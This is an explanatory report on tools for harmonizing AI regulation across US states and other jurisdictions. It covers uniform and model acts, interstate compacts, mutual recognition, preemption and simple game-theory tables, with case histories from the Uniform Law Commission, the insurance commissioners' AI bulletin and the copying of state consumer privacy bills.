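# Model acts, interstate compacts and mutual recognition as tools for harmonizing AI rules

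## Different rules for the same AI model, and the tools for aligning them

Harmonization means making the rules of several jurisdictions the same, or at least compatible. A *jurisdiction* is a state, country or union with the power to make and enforce its own rules, such as California, the United States, Japan or the European Union. Governments have harmonized their rules on commercial contracts, driver's licenses and the safety of electrical goods, sometimes over decades. They now face the same task with artificial intelligence (AI), because a company that builds a large AI model usually offers it in every state and most countries at once, while each government writes its own safety rules.

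Much of the current lawmaking concerns *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Legislators needed a definition that companies could check themselves, so they relied mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model. According to *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), a survey by the law firm Goodwin, a frontier model is one that learns from broad data, suits a wide range of tasks and took more than 10^26 computational operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to develop.

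### Who makes the rules

A US state can regulate almost any business that serves its residents, and it needs no federal permission as long as its law does not conflict with federal law or the Constitution. Goodwin counted more than 1,500 AI bills in statehouses in 2026, after 150 became law in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reported that 29 states had enacted AI laws in the first half of the year. Many of these laws deal with one use of AI, such as companion chatbots or hiring software. California, New York and Illinois have also enacted safety laws for frontier models.

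Congress could write one rule for the whole country, but the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that AI bills were still in committee as members prepared for the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained to his party's leaders in a letter dated November 19 that the Senate "is acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the change could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

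The president can direct federal agencies and use powers that Congress has already granted, such as export controls. These powers are broad, but the White House has so far made little use of them on safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a June 2026 executive order that set up only a voluntary arrangement, under which companies may give the government access to a model before releasing it.

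The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most far-reaching AI law outside the United States. It applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. South Korea and China also have binding AI rules.

These rules can all apply to one model because most of them depend on where people use it. A car maker can build a special version for a state with strict exhaust limits. An AI developer can similarly vary surface features, for example by showing a warning only to users in one state. But it cannot vary the safety work that comes before release, because there is only one model to test. A risk assessment that one state requires therefore covers the model that people in other states use too.

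### Duplication, conflict and gaps

CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks, including state bills, the EU's rules and voluntary company commitments, and found the same four measures in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the model's risks, and reducing those risks. The problems come from differences in the details, and different kinds of problems call for different remedies.

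*Duplicated duties* require a company to do nearly the same thing more than once. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and somebody dies as a result. According to CSIS, the developer would have 72 hours to report the incident under New York's law and 15 days under California's. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows ten days after a death. The developer can meet all three deadlines by working to the shortest, but it still has to prepare three filings for three authorities, each with its own definition of an incident.

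*Conflicting duties* are worse, because the company cannot obey one without breaking the other. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a model to evaluate it. If the Commission requested access while such a directive was in force, the developer would have to disobey either the Commission or the US government. Conflicts this direct seem to be rare among the frontier safety laws themselves, which differ mostly in scope and timing.

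*Gaps* are cases that no rule covers. The heaviest duties in the AI Act begin at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which listed three models above the state threshold and around fifteen between the two thresholds. The count is based on estimates because developers seldom publish how many operations they used. A company that released one of those fifteen models only in the United States would have no duties under any frontier safety law, though ordinary negligence and fraud law would still apply.

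Harmonization helps with some of these problems more than others. If every state copied California's text, the duplicated definitions and mismatched deadlines would disappear, but models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would remain as unregulated as before.

### What each tool aligns

In a hypothetical case, Ohio requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while Oregon allows 15 days. Both states want to spare developers from dealing with two different deadlines, though no higher authority requires them to.

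States could enact the same text. A *uniform act* is a statute that a drafting body writes for all states to enact in the same or nearly the same words. A *model act* is a draft that states may adapt or enact in part. If Ohio and Oregon both pass a uniform act with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, their statutes will match at first but can diverge later. Oregon's legislature can amend its version the following year, and Ohio's courts can read the word "incident" more broadly than Oregon's do.

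An *interstate compact* is an agreement between US states that aligns their obligations to each other. Each state's legislature enacts it, and it binds the states as both a contract and a statute. If the 72-hour deadline is in a compact, Oregon cannot lengthen it on its own and remain a member in good standing, because Ohio has a contractual claim to the deadline.

*Mutual recognition* leaves both deadlines in place, but jurisdictions accept each other's rules, or each other's test results, as good enough. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), a study for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, explains how these two versions differ. Recognition of rules requires each side to regard the other's objectives as equivalent to its own. Oregon would treat a developer that complies with Ohio's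 reporting rule as complying with Oregon's, and Ohio would do the same for a developer that complies with Oregon's rule.

Recognition of tests requires much less agreement. It concerns *conformity assessment*, the testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether a product or organization meets a rule. For example, an Ohio laboratory tests a product against Oregon's requirements, and Oregon accepts the certificate without repeating the work. Correia de Brito and colleagues stress that the importing side keeps all its safety objectives and need not change its procedures. It accepts that the foreign tester is competent and knows the importer's rules. Confidence in the tester usually rests on *accreditation*, an authority's formal confirmation that a tester or auditor is competent.

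The closest AI equivalent of a laboratory test is an *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might measure how far a model can get in breaking into a computer network without human help. Under mutual recognition, Oregon would accept such a result from an evaluator that Ohio had approved.

A jurisdiction can also act alone by adopting an *equivalence clause*, which treats compliance with another government's rule as compliance with the jurisdiction's own. For example, Oregon could count a report filed in Ohio as meeting Oregon's reporting rule, whether or not Ohio offers anything in return. Oregon would still decide which rules are equivalent, and could later reverse that decision.

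All of these tools depend on consent, and a state that stays out keeps its own law. Two other ways to reach a single rule do not need a state's consent. One is *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress could set a single deadline and forbid the states to set any other, whether or not Ohio agreed. Preemption can be narrow. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would displace state law only on the catastrophic-risk issues that the bill itself covers, according to a release on Capitol Releases. Preemption can also remove state law without replacing it, as the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress dropped in 2025 would have done.

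The AI Act is an EU regulation, which means it applies directly in all 27 member countries without their parliaments voting to adopt it. An EU directive, by contrast, sets goals and leaves each country to write its own law. Member governments help make regulations, but they decide by qualified majority, so a country that votes against a regulation is still bound by it.

### When a shared text holds by itself

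Whether states need anything stronger than a shared text depends on what each of them gains by departing from it. The two tables below illustrate this using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The first number in each cell is the benefit to Ohio, and the second is the benefit to Oregon. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

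In the first case, Ohio and Oregon can choose between two texts. Ohio prefers text A and Oregon prefers text B, each because that text fits its existing statutes. Both states benefit from choosing the same text, since developers can then follow one procedure and each state's agency can learn from the other's decisions.

| Invented numbers | Oregon enacts text A | Oregon enacts text B |
|---|---|---|
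| **Ohio enacts text A** | 10, 8 | 4, 4 |
| **Ohio enacts text B** | 4, 4 | 8, 10 |

Once Ohio and Oregon have agreed on text A, Oregon's benefit falls from 8 to 4 if it alone switches to B, and Ohio's falls from 10 to 4 if it alone switches. Neither state gains by switching alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, so the agreement needs no court or penalty. The same is true if both have agreed on B.

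The states still have to settle on the same text. Suppose the two legislatures act in the same season without consulting each other. If Ohio picks A with probability p, Oregon can expect a benefit of 8p + 4(1 − p) from enacting A and 4p + 10(1 − p) from enacting B. The two are equal when p is 0.6. By the same reasoning, Oregon picks its own favorite, B, with probability 0.6. When both choose at those odds, the texts match only 48 percent of the time, and each state can expect a benefit of 6.4. That is less than the 8 it would get if both enacted the text it likes less. An outside drafter with no power over either state can therefore help both by proposing one text.

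In the second case, the states have already enacted identical laws, and each must decide whether to pay for auditors, investigators and lawyers to enforce them. If Ohio's staff find a dangerous flaw and make the developer fix it, people in Oregon also get the repaired model, even if Oregon paid for no enforcement.

| Invented numbers | Oregon enforces | Oregon does not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| **Ohio enforces** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
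| **Ohio does not enforce** | 10, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Oregon enforces, Ohio gets 8 by enforcing too and 10 by leaving the work to Oregon. If Oregon does not enforce, Ohio gets 3 by enforcing alone and 4 by not enforcing either. Ohio therefore does better by not enforcing whatever Oregon does, and the same is true for Oregon. Each state ends up with 4, when each would have gotten 8 if both had enforced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a shared text does nothing to solve it, because the payoffs depend on whether the agencies enforce the text once it is law.

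A penalty of more than 2 points for failing to enforce would make enforcing the better choice for Ohio, whatever Oregon does. With a penalty of 3, for example, Ohio gets 8 by sharing the work and 7 by leaving it to Oregon. If Oregon does not enforce, Ohio gets 3 by enforcing and 1 by not enforcing.

Repetition can sometimes keep states enforcing without a penalty. Suppose that the states face this choice every year, and that each will stop enforcing for good once the other stops. A state that quits gains 2 points in the first year and loses 4 in every later year. If it values a point next year at a fraction d of a point now, the later losses add up to 4d/(1 − d), which is at least 2 whenever d is at least one third. Most governments are presumably that patient.

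But the calculation assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. If an agency opens no investigations, a neighboring state cannot easily tell whether it is idle or has found nothing to investigate. The threat is also weaker among fifty states, since few would abandon their own enforcement to punish one laggard. A penalty agreed in advance is more dependable. Legislatures can accept one by joining a compact, and Congress can create one by attaching conditions to federal money, but a body that only drafts statutes cannot impose one.

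## Uniform acts and model acts

Most uniform acts in the United States come from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes and then has to persuade each state to pass them. Representatives of seven states founded it in 1892, and every state had joined by 1912. Gary and Rosenberg (2021), in *Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission*, report that the founders worried Congress would override state law if the states' rules on trade and family matters stayed inconsistent, and thought matching state statutes would remove the reason to do so.

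The Uniform Law Commission (2026) has more than 350 members, all of them lawyers, including judges, law professors and state legislators. Each state decides how many commissioners to send and how to choose them, and in most states the governor appoints them. Commissioners are unpaid. State legislatures supply most of the commission's budget, and the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *Report of the Illinois Delegation to the National Conference of Commissioners* (2024) gives that state's share for the 2025 fiscal year as $98,395.

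The Uniform Law Commission also drafts model acts, for subjects where full uniformity matters less. For example, its Model Public-Health Emergency Authority Act of 2023 sets out what a governor may do in an epidemic, and it causes few problems if governors of neighboring states have slightly different powers.

### From proposal to statute

A state bar association, a government agency, an industry group or a commissioner can propose a subject for an act. The Commission may give the proposal to a study committee, which researches the law, asks interested groups whether they would support an act, and recommends whether to draft one. If the Commission's executive committee decides to proceed, it appoints a drafting committee and hires a "reporter", usually a law professor, to write the text. Drafting meetings are open to the public, and affected industries and advocacy groups can send observers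 to join the discussion.

The commissioners then debate the draft line by line at their annual meeting, held each summer. They must do this at two annual meetings, with few exceptions, and the drafting committee usually spends the year between them rewriting. Each state then casts one vote, regardless of how many commissioners it sent. Approval requires yes votes from a majority of the states present and from at least twenty states.

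An approved act has no legal force until a legislature passes it. Commissioners have a duty to try to get it introduced in their own state, unless they think it is wrong for that state. In Wisconsin, according to Gary and Rosenberg, the delegation first asks specialists in the state bar for comments. The legislature's drafting office then reconciles the text with existing statutes, and the bill goes through committees and amendments like any other.

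Gary and Rosenberg write that an act usually needs at least one year of study and two years of drafting before it reaches its first legislature. Adoption by the other states takes longer. An act on collecting child support across state lines spread quickly. The Commission approved it in 1950, and by 1957 every state had that act or something close to it. The Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales, bank payments, secured loans and other business transactions, took ten years to draft and another fourteen to spread across the country.

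Legislatures sometimes pass a law on a subject before the Commission has approved an act on it, as Wisconsin did when it authorized limited liability companies, a form of business that protects its owners from the company's debts.

### Adoption counts

The Commission has drafted more than 300 acts, and Illinois has enacted 126 uniform and model acts. The table below shows how widely thirteen of the best-known successes and failures spread. Most of the figures come from Gary and Rosenberg. The Sales Act count is from Smythe's *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States but Not Others?*, and the Transfers to Minors Act count is from Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026). The figures for trade secrets and electronic transactions are from the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2025) and *Acts Overview*.

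| Act | Approved | Where it became law |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiable Instruments Law | 1896 | Every state |
| Uniform Sales Act | 1906 | 34 states by 1947 |
| Uniform Partnership Act | 1914 | Every state except Louisiana |
| Uniform Statute of Limitations Act | 1937 | None |
| Uniform Commercial Code | 1951 | Every state, in whole or in part |
| Uniform Probate Code | 1969 | Fewer than half the states in full |
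| Uniform Trade Secrets Act | 1979 | 52 jurisdictions, counting territories |
| Uniform Marital Property Act | 1983 | Wisconsin |
| Uniform Transfers to Minors Act | 1983 | Every state |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | 1999 | Almost every state |
| Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act | 1999 | Virginia and Maryland |
| Uniform Trust Code | 2000 | About two thirds of the states by 2021 |
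| Revised Articles 2 and 2A of the Commercial Code | 2002 | None; the Commission withdrew them in 2011 |

The acts that reached every state mostly deal with things that cross state lines. The Negotiable Instruments Law covered checks and promissory notes, which are worth less if a bank in another state may treat them differently. The Marital Property Act would have given spouses joint and equal ownership of marital property. States disagree about that, and a couple in Ohio loses little if couples in Oregon live under another rule. Only Wisconsin had enacted the act when the Commission relabeled it a model act.

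Subject matter doesn't explain everything, though. Software crosses state lines as easily as checks do, but the Computer Information Transactions Act still failed. It began as a new article of the Commercial Code, a joint project with the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1999) describes the main dispute, over "shrinkwrap" licenses, whose terms buyers found inside the box after paying. The draft would usually have bound buyers who used the program after having a chance to read the terms. Large software companies favored enforcing these licenses, and the draft's many critics included consumer groups, librarians, film studios and the Federal Trade Commission.

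In April 1999, the American Law Institute withdrew from drafting what became the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act. The Uniform Law Commission approved the act on its own that July, but only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. A few other states, including Iowa, passed laws to shield their residents from it.

### Local amendments and court rulings

Adoption counts overstate how uniform the law is, because states can change the text before passing it. *Comparison Uniform Law Interstate Compact* (2024), by APHSA, an association of state human services agencies, notes that legislatures may make changes to suit local needs, even though the Commission urges them to enact the text as written. Gary and Rosenberg write that Wisconsin often changes uniform acts, for instance to keep an exception from its existing law. Some changes are so extensive that the result may no longer count as an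 enactment. The Commission's staff and drafters judge whether each state's version is "virtually identical" or "substantially similar".

Many of these changes are needed to get a bill passed. Stradley Ronon reports that a uniform act on debt-collection lawsuits would probably need amendments in Pennsylvania to satisfy a Philadelphia legal aid organization. A legislature that insisted on the exact text might pass no act. The drafters of the Commercial Code accepted many such changes, though Gary and Rosenberg note that the drafters found the extent of the changes troubling.

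Courts can also interpret identical statutes differently, because each state's highest court has the final word on what its statutes mean. Uniform acts usually contain a clause calling for judges to consider the need for uniformity, but judges can do so and still disagree. Kobayashi and Ribstein discuss a well-known example. A company called ProCD sold the public a cheap version of its telephone database, with a license inside the box that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online for a fee. A federal trial court held that Wisconsin's version of the Uniform Commercial Code did not bind him to terms that were not printed on the outside of the package. The appeals court held that he was bound under the same statute.

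The Code's wording had not changed between the two rulings. A statute on AI incidents or catastrophic risk would contain newer, less familiar terms for courts to disagree about.

Updating an act can temporarily increase the differences between state laws, since some states enact the new version years before others. Kobayashi and Ribstein argue that this makes the Commission slow to revise. It has to weigh the need for a change against the uniformity it would lose, then repeat the whole procedure. The Commission appointed a committee to update the Trade Secrets Act in July 2025, forty years after the last amendments. An AI law that defines its scope by the amount of training computation would probably need updating much sooner.

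### Pressure from Congress

States agreed on the text of two of the Commission's most successful acts partly because of a push from Washington, although the table might suggest they needed none.

The Uniform Interstate Family Support Act, which replaced the 1950 child-support act, settles which state's courts control a support order when the parents live in different states. The Commission first approved it in 1992 and amended it in 1996. Most states had enacted some version by then, but Congress wanted all of them to have the same one. The welfare reform law of August 1996 (the Personal Responsibility and Work Opportunity Reconciliation Act) required each state to have the amended text in force by January 1, 1998, as a condition of receiving federal child-support money. The federal government pays about two thirds of the cost of running state child-support programs, so no state could easily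 refuse. Every state enacted the act. Congress set a similar condition in 2014 to get the states to adopt a 2008 revision.

The states might have adopted uniform rules without the money. All of them had adopted the 1950 act before Congress set up the child-support grants in 1975, so they evidently saw the need for common rules. The grant condition got them to adopt a single version, and to do it within sixteen months, whereas the earlier act had taken seven years.

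The other case is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a contract or signature does not lose its legal effect merely because it is electronic. The Commission approved it in 1999, and Congress passed a similar rule for interstate commerce a year later in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). The federal rule would ordinarily preempt conflicting state law, but E-SIGN lets a state replace it by enacting the Commission's 1999 text. A state can also write its own procedures if they are consistent with E-SIGN and do not favor a particular technology.

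This gives legislatures a reason to leave the wording alone, because federal law may override any exceptions a state adds. California, the first state to enact the act, had already added many exceptions in 1999, and lawyers then had to work out whether its version still qualified. Congress could use the same design for AI by setting a federal rule that gives way in any state that enacts an agreed text. States would not have to act, and the federal rule would apply in those that didn't.

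Congress can also influence the states just by seeming likely to legislate. Kobayashi and Ribstein note that the Commercial Code was written partly because of congressional efforts to write a federal law of sales, and Gary and Rosenberg think the Code's success then discouraged federal legislation. The effect of this threat is hard to measure. Failed acts faced it too. One commentator warned at the time that the Federal Trade Commission might override the software act, and most states rejected the act anyway.

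Still, the Negotiable Instruments Law, the Commercial Code and the Transfers to Minors Act all reached every state without Congress making federal money conditional on adoption. The record suggests that states can agree by themselves on a text that most of them want, and that Congress can make them agree sooner and with fewer differences between their versions.

### Which acts states accept, and who shapes them

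Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996), in *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, tested whether legislatures choose sensibly among the Commission's proposals. They used cost-benefit analysis to judge where uniformity was worthwhile, and compared the results with the proposals states had enacted. Uniformity can save businesses the cost of learning many different laws, and it lets courts and lawyers build on each other's work. But it also prevents states from experimenting or fitting the law to local conditions.

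They found that states mostly adopt the acts for which uniformity is worthwhile. In their later article on software sales, they add that acts the Commission produced alone had not, on average, been widely adopted, while legislatures passed revisions of the Commercial Code almost as a formality. The finding fits the table fairly well, but it depends on their judgment of where uniformity is worthwhile, and someone who weighed the drawbacks differently could reach a different answer.

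But Ribstein and Kobayashi also found that the Commission drafts many acts for which the drawbacks of uniformity outweigh the benefits, and that its influence gets some of them enacted anyway. The later article suggests how this happens. Legislators trust the Commission because it produced the Commercial Code, so a bill that mainly serves one industry looks more respectable with the Commission's name on it. A published text also gives states something to converge on, as the drafter did for Ohio and Oregon in the game with texts A and B. States may converge on that text even if it is worse than what they would have reached on their own.

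Kobayashi and Ribstein think states can often manage without the Commission. Their main example is the law of limited liability companies, where a model law from the American Bar Association produced more uniformity over the period they studied than the Commission's act did. Wisconsin's lawyers had drafts of the Commission's act but preferred to work from the bar association's prototype.

The Commission's critics also ask whose interests its drafts reflect. Schwartz and Scott (1995), in *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures*, treat the Commission and the American Law Institute as legislatures without voters. They argue that whether these bodies write precise rules or vague standards depends more on their structure than on conscious policy choice. In Kobayashi and Ribstein's account of the model, the result depends on whether one interest group dominates and how much the drafters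 know about the subject.

If one group dominates and the drafters are well informed, Schwartz and Scott's model predicts precise rules that suit that group. Their evidence includes the Commercial Code's articles on bank payments and secured loans, whose clear rules favor banks and finance companies. If strong groups compete, the drafters tend to keep existing law, as they did when they revised the article on bulk sales. If no group dominates, they write vague standards such as "good faith", which leave the decision to judges. Drafters have little money to check what lobbyists tell them. The committees meet for long weekends around the country, so poorly funded groups have trouble attending.

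Scott later argued in *The Rise and Fall of Article 2* that the model had predicted the collapse of the Commercial Code revision that the Commission withdrew in 2011. By then organized industries were competing over a text that academics had originally dominated, a situation in which the model predicts stalemate.

Not everyone accepts this. *Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"*, a reply to Scott, largely sides with the law professors Peter Alces and David Frisch, who had criticized his model in detail. Overby (1996), in *Modeling UCC Drafting*, questions the complaint that the drafters failed because they did not produce an efficient, pro-consumer code. *An Economic Assessment of UCITA*, a defense of the software act, disputes the idea that states would do better by themselves. It argues that the states had not written special rules for retail software despite having had two decades to do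 so, and that a state adopting the act could still modify it.

The best answer to the critics is probably that states can refuse an act, as most did with the software act. But refusing a bad text doesn't give a state a good one, and the states that rejected the software act were left with the uncertainty it was meant to end.

### The Commission's work on AI

In September 2023, the Commission announced its first AI committee, a study committee on state governments' use of AI. CDIA, the trade association for credit reporting companies, quotes the committee's charge, which covers the purchase of AI tools, audits, disclosure of what a tool can do, protection against bias, and ways for people to appeal. The charge does not cover the safety of models that private companies build.

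In April 2024 the committee received a memorandum on existing rules, the Uniform Law Commission's *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI* (2024), which describes proposals that had little in common. A New York bill would have banned state purchases of AI unless a law specifically authorized them. Arizona had already funded chatbots to help people communicate with the police. An Alaska bill would have required agencies to get people's consent before an AI system used their sensitive data.

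In April 2026 the Uniform Law Commission still listed the group among its study committees, two and a half years after announcing it. A newer committee on mental privacy and brain data touches on AI, but the Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists seven new projects, none of them about AI. None of the four acts the Commission approved in July 2026 was about AI either.

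The Commission's usual caution may be part of the explanation. Gary and Rosenberg note that it tries to avoid politically controversial subjects, and Kobayashi and Ribstein say it generally waits until the direction of state legislation is clear. In a fast-moving field, it can therefore act too late. For example, it approved its Uniform Personal Data Protection Act in 2021, after Virginia had passed the privacy statute that other states later copied.

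If the Commission started studying a frontier AI act in January 2027, with a year of study and two of drafting, the states could vote on it in the summer of 2029 at the earliest, and more likely in 2030. Legislatures would take it up after that. By then, California, New York and Illinois will have enforced their own statutes for years, and each will have agencies and companies used to its wording.

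A few companies build frontier models, and they know far more about them than the lawyers on a drafting committee would. If Schwartz and Scott are right, the committee would write precise rules that suit those companies, or something close to existing law if safety groups and other industries organized against them. This is only a prediction, and Schwartz and Scott's evidence comes from commercial law.

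### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

State insurance regulators moved much faster. Their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI on December 4, 2023. Regulators from 15 states worked on it and released three versions for comment in the preceding months, according to Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight*. Insurers that follow the bulletin keep a written AI program that covers governance, notice to consumers, risk controls, supervision of outside vendors, and answers to regulators' questions.

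Less than four months later, by late March 2024, eight states had adopted the bulletin (InsureReinsure, *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers*, 2024). By March 2025, 24 had adopted it with little or no change to the text (Quarles, *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin*, 2025). Adoption then seems to have leveled off, since about half the states had adopted it in full or in part by April 2026 (Hilton, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, 2026). The association's official list, updated on May 1, carries a warning that a listed state's version may not contain every element of the model (NAIC, 2026).

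The bulletin is not a model law or regulation, and it spread faster than a uniform act because no legislature had to vote on it. JD Supra describes it as a reminder that existing insurance law, including the ban on unfair trade practices, applies to decisions that insurers make with AI. An insurance commissioner already has the power to enforce existing law and can issue a notice explaining how it applies to new technology. Adopting the bulletin can therefore take only weeks, and it contains little to dispute.

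For the same reason, the bulletin can't do much that existing law doesn't already allow. Colorado went further and wrote binding regulations for life insurers, which InsureReinsure describes as more prescriptive than the bulletin. New York drafted its own guidance. A bulletin on frontier AI would face a more basic problem, since most states have no agency that supervises AI developers and no safety statute for one to interpret.

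## How states copied a consumer privacy bill

States can also end up with similar statutes because legislators copy each other's bills, without an official drafter. In 2019, the Uniform Law Commission started work on a consumer privacy act, and a Washington state senator introduced a consumer privacy bill. No state has enacted the Commission's act. Washington never enacted the senator's bill either, but more than 20 other states have passed versions of it, according to the news site GeekWire.

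California passed the first broad consumer privacy law in 2018, giving people rights over the data that most large businesses hold about them. Congress has not passed a national equivalent. *Laboratories of Capture*, a report by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the advocacy group Issue One, describes how bills in 2022 and 2024 failed because of disputes over enforcement, individual rights and the preemption of state law.

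### The Commission's act

In July 2021, the state delegations approved the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Personal Data Protection Act* (2021) by 52 votes to 1. Only Maine voted against it, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper's *A Step Toward a Uniform State Privacy Law* (2021).

The act regulates personal data according to how a company uses it. A company does not need consent for a "compatible" use, which is one that people would ordinarily expect or benefit substantially from. For instance, a shop may use a customer's address to deliver an order. An "incompatible" use is unexpected but unlikely to do much harm or good, as when an app sells user data to firms that calculate credit scores. The company must tell people about such a use and let them refuse it, and it needs their signed consent if the data are sensitive, such as a diagnosis or a real-time location. The act bans uses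 that are likely to cause significant harm. It also requires companies to publish a privacy policy, assess their privacy risks, and let people obtain and correct their records.

California, Virginia and Colorado had already chosen an approach that relies more on individuals' rights to object. The table compares the four texts as they stood in 2021. It draws on the act's official comments and on *The Uniform Law Commission's "Privacy Bill" Fails to Protect Privacy* (Schroeder, 2022), a critique for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The enforcement entries also use *A Post-Mortem on State Privacy Legislation* (Jerome, 2021) and the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

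| | Uniform act | California | Virginia | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right to have data deleted** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Right to keep data out of targeted advertising** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Companies must obey a browser's opt-out signal** | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Who can enforce the law** | Attorney general, and individuals if the state allows it | State officials, and individuals after some data breaches | Attorney general | Attorney general and local prosecutors |

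The drafters left out a right to deletion because companies often have legitimate reasons to keep data, and because it is hard to confirm that every copy is gone. They allowed targeted advertising without consent partly to spare people more pop-up windows. They left the most disputed question, whether individuals could sue, to each state's existing consumer protection law and offered an optional clause barring such lawsuits. Troutman Pepper pointed out that this only moved the dispute to the legislatures.

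Under the act's equivalence clause, a company also complies with the act if it obeys another jurisdiction's privacy law that the state's attorney general finds at least as protective. The drafters wanted to let companies settle on one set of practices. Georgetown Law Technology Review's *The ULC's Mismatched Priorities Resulted in a Privacy Act No State Should* objects that if companies can comply by following existing laws, a state has no reason to adopt the act. This objection overlooks smaller companies, which California and Virginia exempt and which the act would cover if they used data in unexpected ways.

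Legislators introduced the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act in only three places. The District of Columbia was first, in October 2021, according to Perkins Coie's *Washington, D.C., Becomes the First Mover on the Uniform Personal Data Protection* (2021), and Oklahoma and Nebraska followed within months. In a letter filed with the D.C. Council's *Uniform Personal Data Protection Act of 2021* (2021), the District's uniform law commissioners argued that the act would protect consumers without "onerous, and often impossible, burdens" on companies. Consumer Federation of America's *LB 1188 Resources* (2022) shows that consumer groups opposed Nebraska's bill, partly because it gave no right to deletion. None of the three enacted the act. In 2024 Nebraska passed a privacy law modeled on Texas's, and in 2026 Oklahoma passed one modeled on Virginia's.

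### From Washington to Virginia

Senator Reuven Carlyle's Washington Privacy Act borrowed concepts from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It would have given people the right to correct and delete their data and to opt out of some uses, and it would have required consent for collecting sensitive data. Only the attorney general could have enforced it. The state Senate passed it 46 to 1 in 2019, but the House wanted individuals to be able to sue. In 2020 both chambers passed versions of the bill but couldn't agree on a common text, and it failed again in 2021.

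Microsoft, which is based in Washington State, backed the bill. Zeng and colleagues found that its lobbying spending in the state rose from about $389,000 in 2018 to more than $1 million in 2019, and that one of its policy directors crossed out sections of the final draft. A coalition led by the state affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the bill and kept its allies in the House from compromising.

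Virginia's legislature passed a version in a few weeks in early 2021. Jerome, who was then a privacy advocate, writes that lawmakers held an informal briefing and then received a copy of the previous year's Washington bill, which suited both Amazon and Microsoft. *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (Reuters, 2021) reported that Amazon wrote the Virginia bill itself, after increasing its political donations in the state tenfold over five years. Both accounts can be true if Amazon's lobbyist worked from the Washington text. Amazon said the story relied on incomplete drafts of documents, and that it would prefer a national law to a "patchwork" of state ones.

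The Virginia sponsor, Senator Marsden, said a broad coalition supported the bill. Jerome replies that Marsden never consulted a privacy or consumer group. At a hearing, Marsden introduced a specialist from the Future of Privacy Forum as a neutral expert and mentioned that the think tank received some corporate money. According to Zeng and colleagues, he did not mention that Amazon funded the group and had referred him to it.

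### How the copies spread

Trade groups helped spread the text to other states. The State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, negotiated Connecticut's 2022 law with its sponsor and helped write Utah's. The coalition's lobbyist told Utah legislators that he hoped other states, and eventually Congress, would adopt the Utah model. A Maine legislator quoted in EPIC's *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025) said lawmakers there rarely heard directly from Facebook, Google or Amazon, because other organizations lobbied for them.

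States had reasons besides lobbying to copy the bill. Colorado's legislators drew on the template in 2021, but the state's attorney general withheld his support until they gave his office more power to write rules. In Kentucky, a senator had spent years proposing a stronger law, and the state Senate passed one of his bills in 2023. The following year the legislature chose a near copy of Virginia's law instead. The main argument for it was that Kentucky should stay in line with other states, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2024). Kentucky faced the same choice as Ohio in the game with texts A and B after Oregon has enacted the text that Ohio likes less.

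No state passed a broad privacy law in 2025, but Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont did in 2026. That brings the total to 23 states, according to a technology trade group's release, *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026). Byte Back counts 24 because it includes Florida, whose law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

### Weak protection or a useful baseline

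Consumer groups think the copied laws do little. In EPIC's *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025), EPIC and another advocacy group, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, graded the 19 laws then in existence. Eight received an F and none an A. One of the graders called almost all of them "copy-and-paste versions of a bill industry originally wrote". The grades reflect the two groups' own idea of a good law, but some of the faults are plain from the texts. Jerome notes that Virginia's law treats biometric data as sensitive but leaves facial recognition outside its scope.

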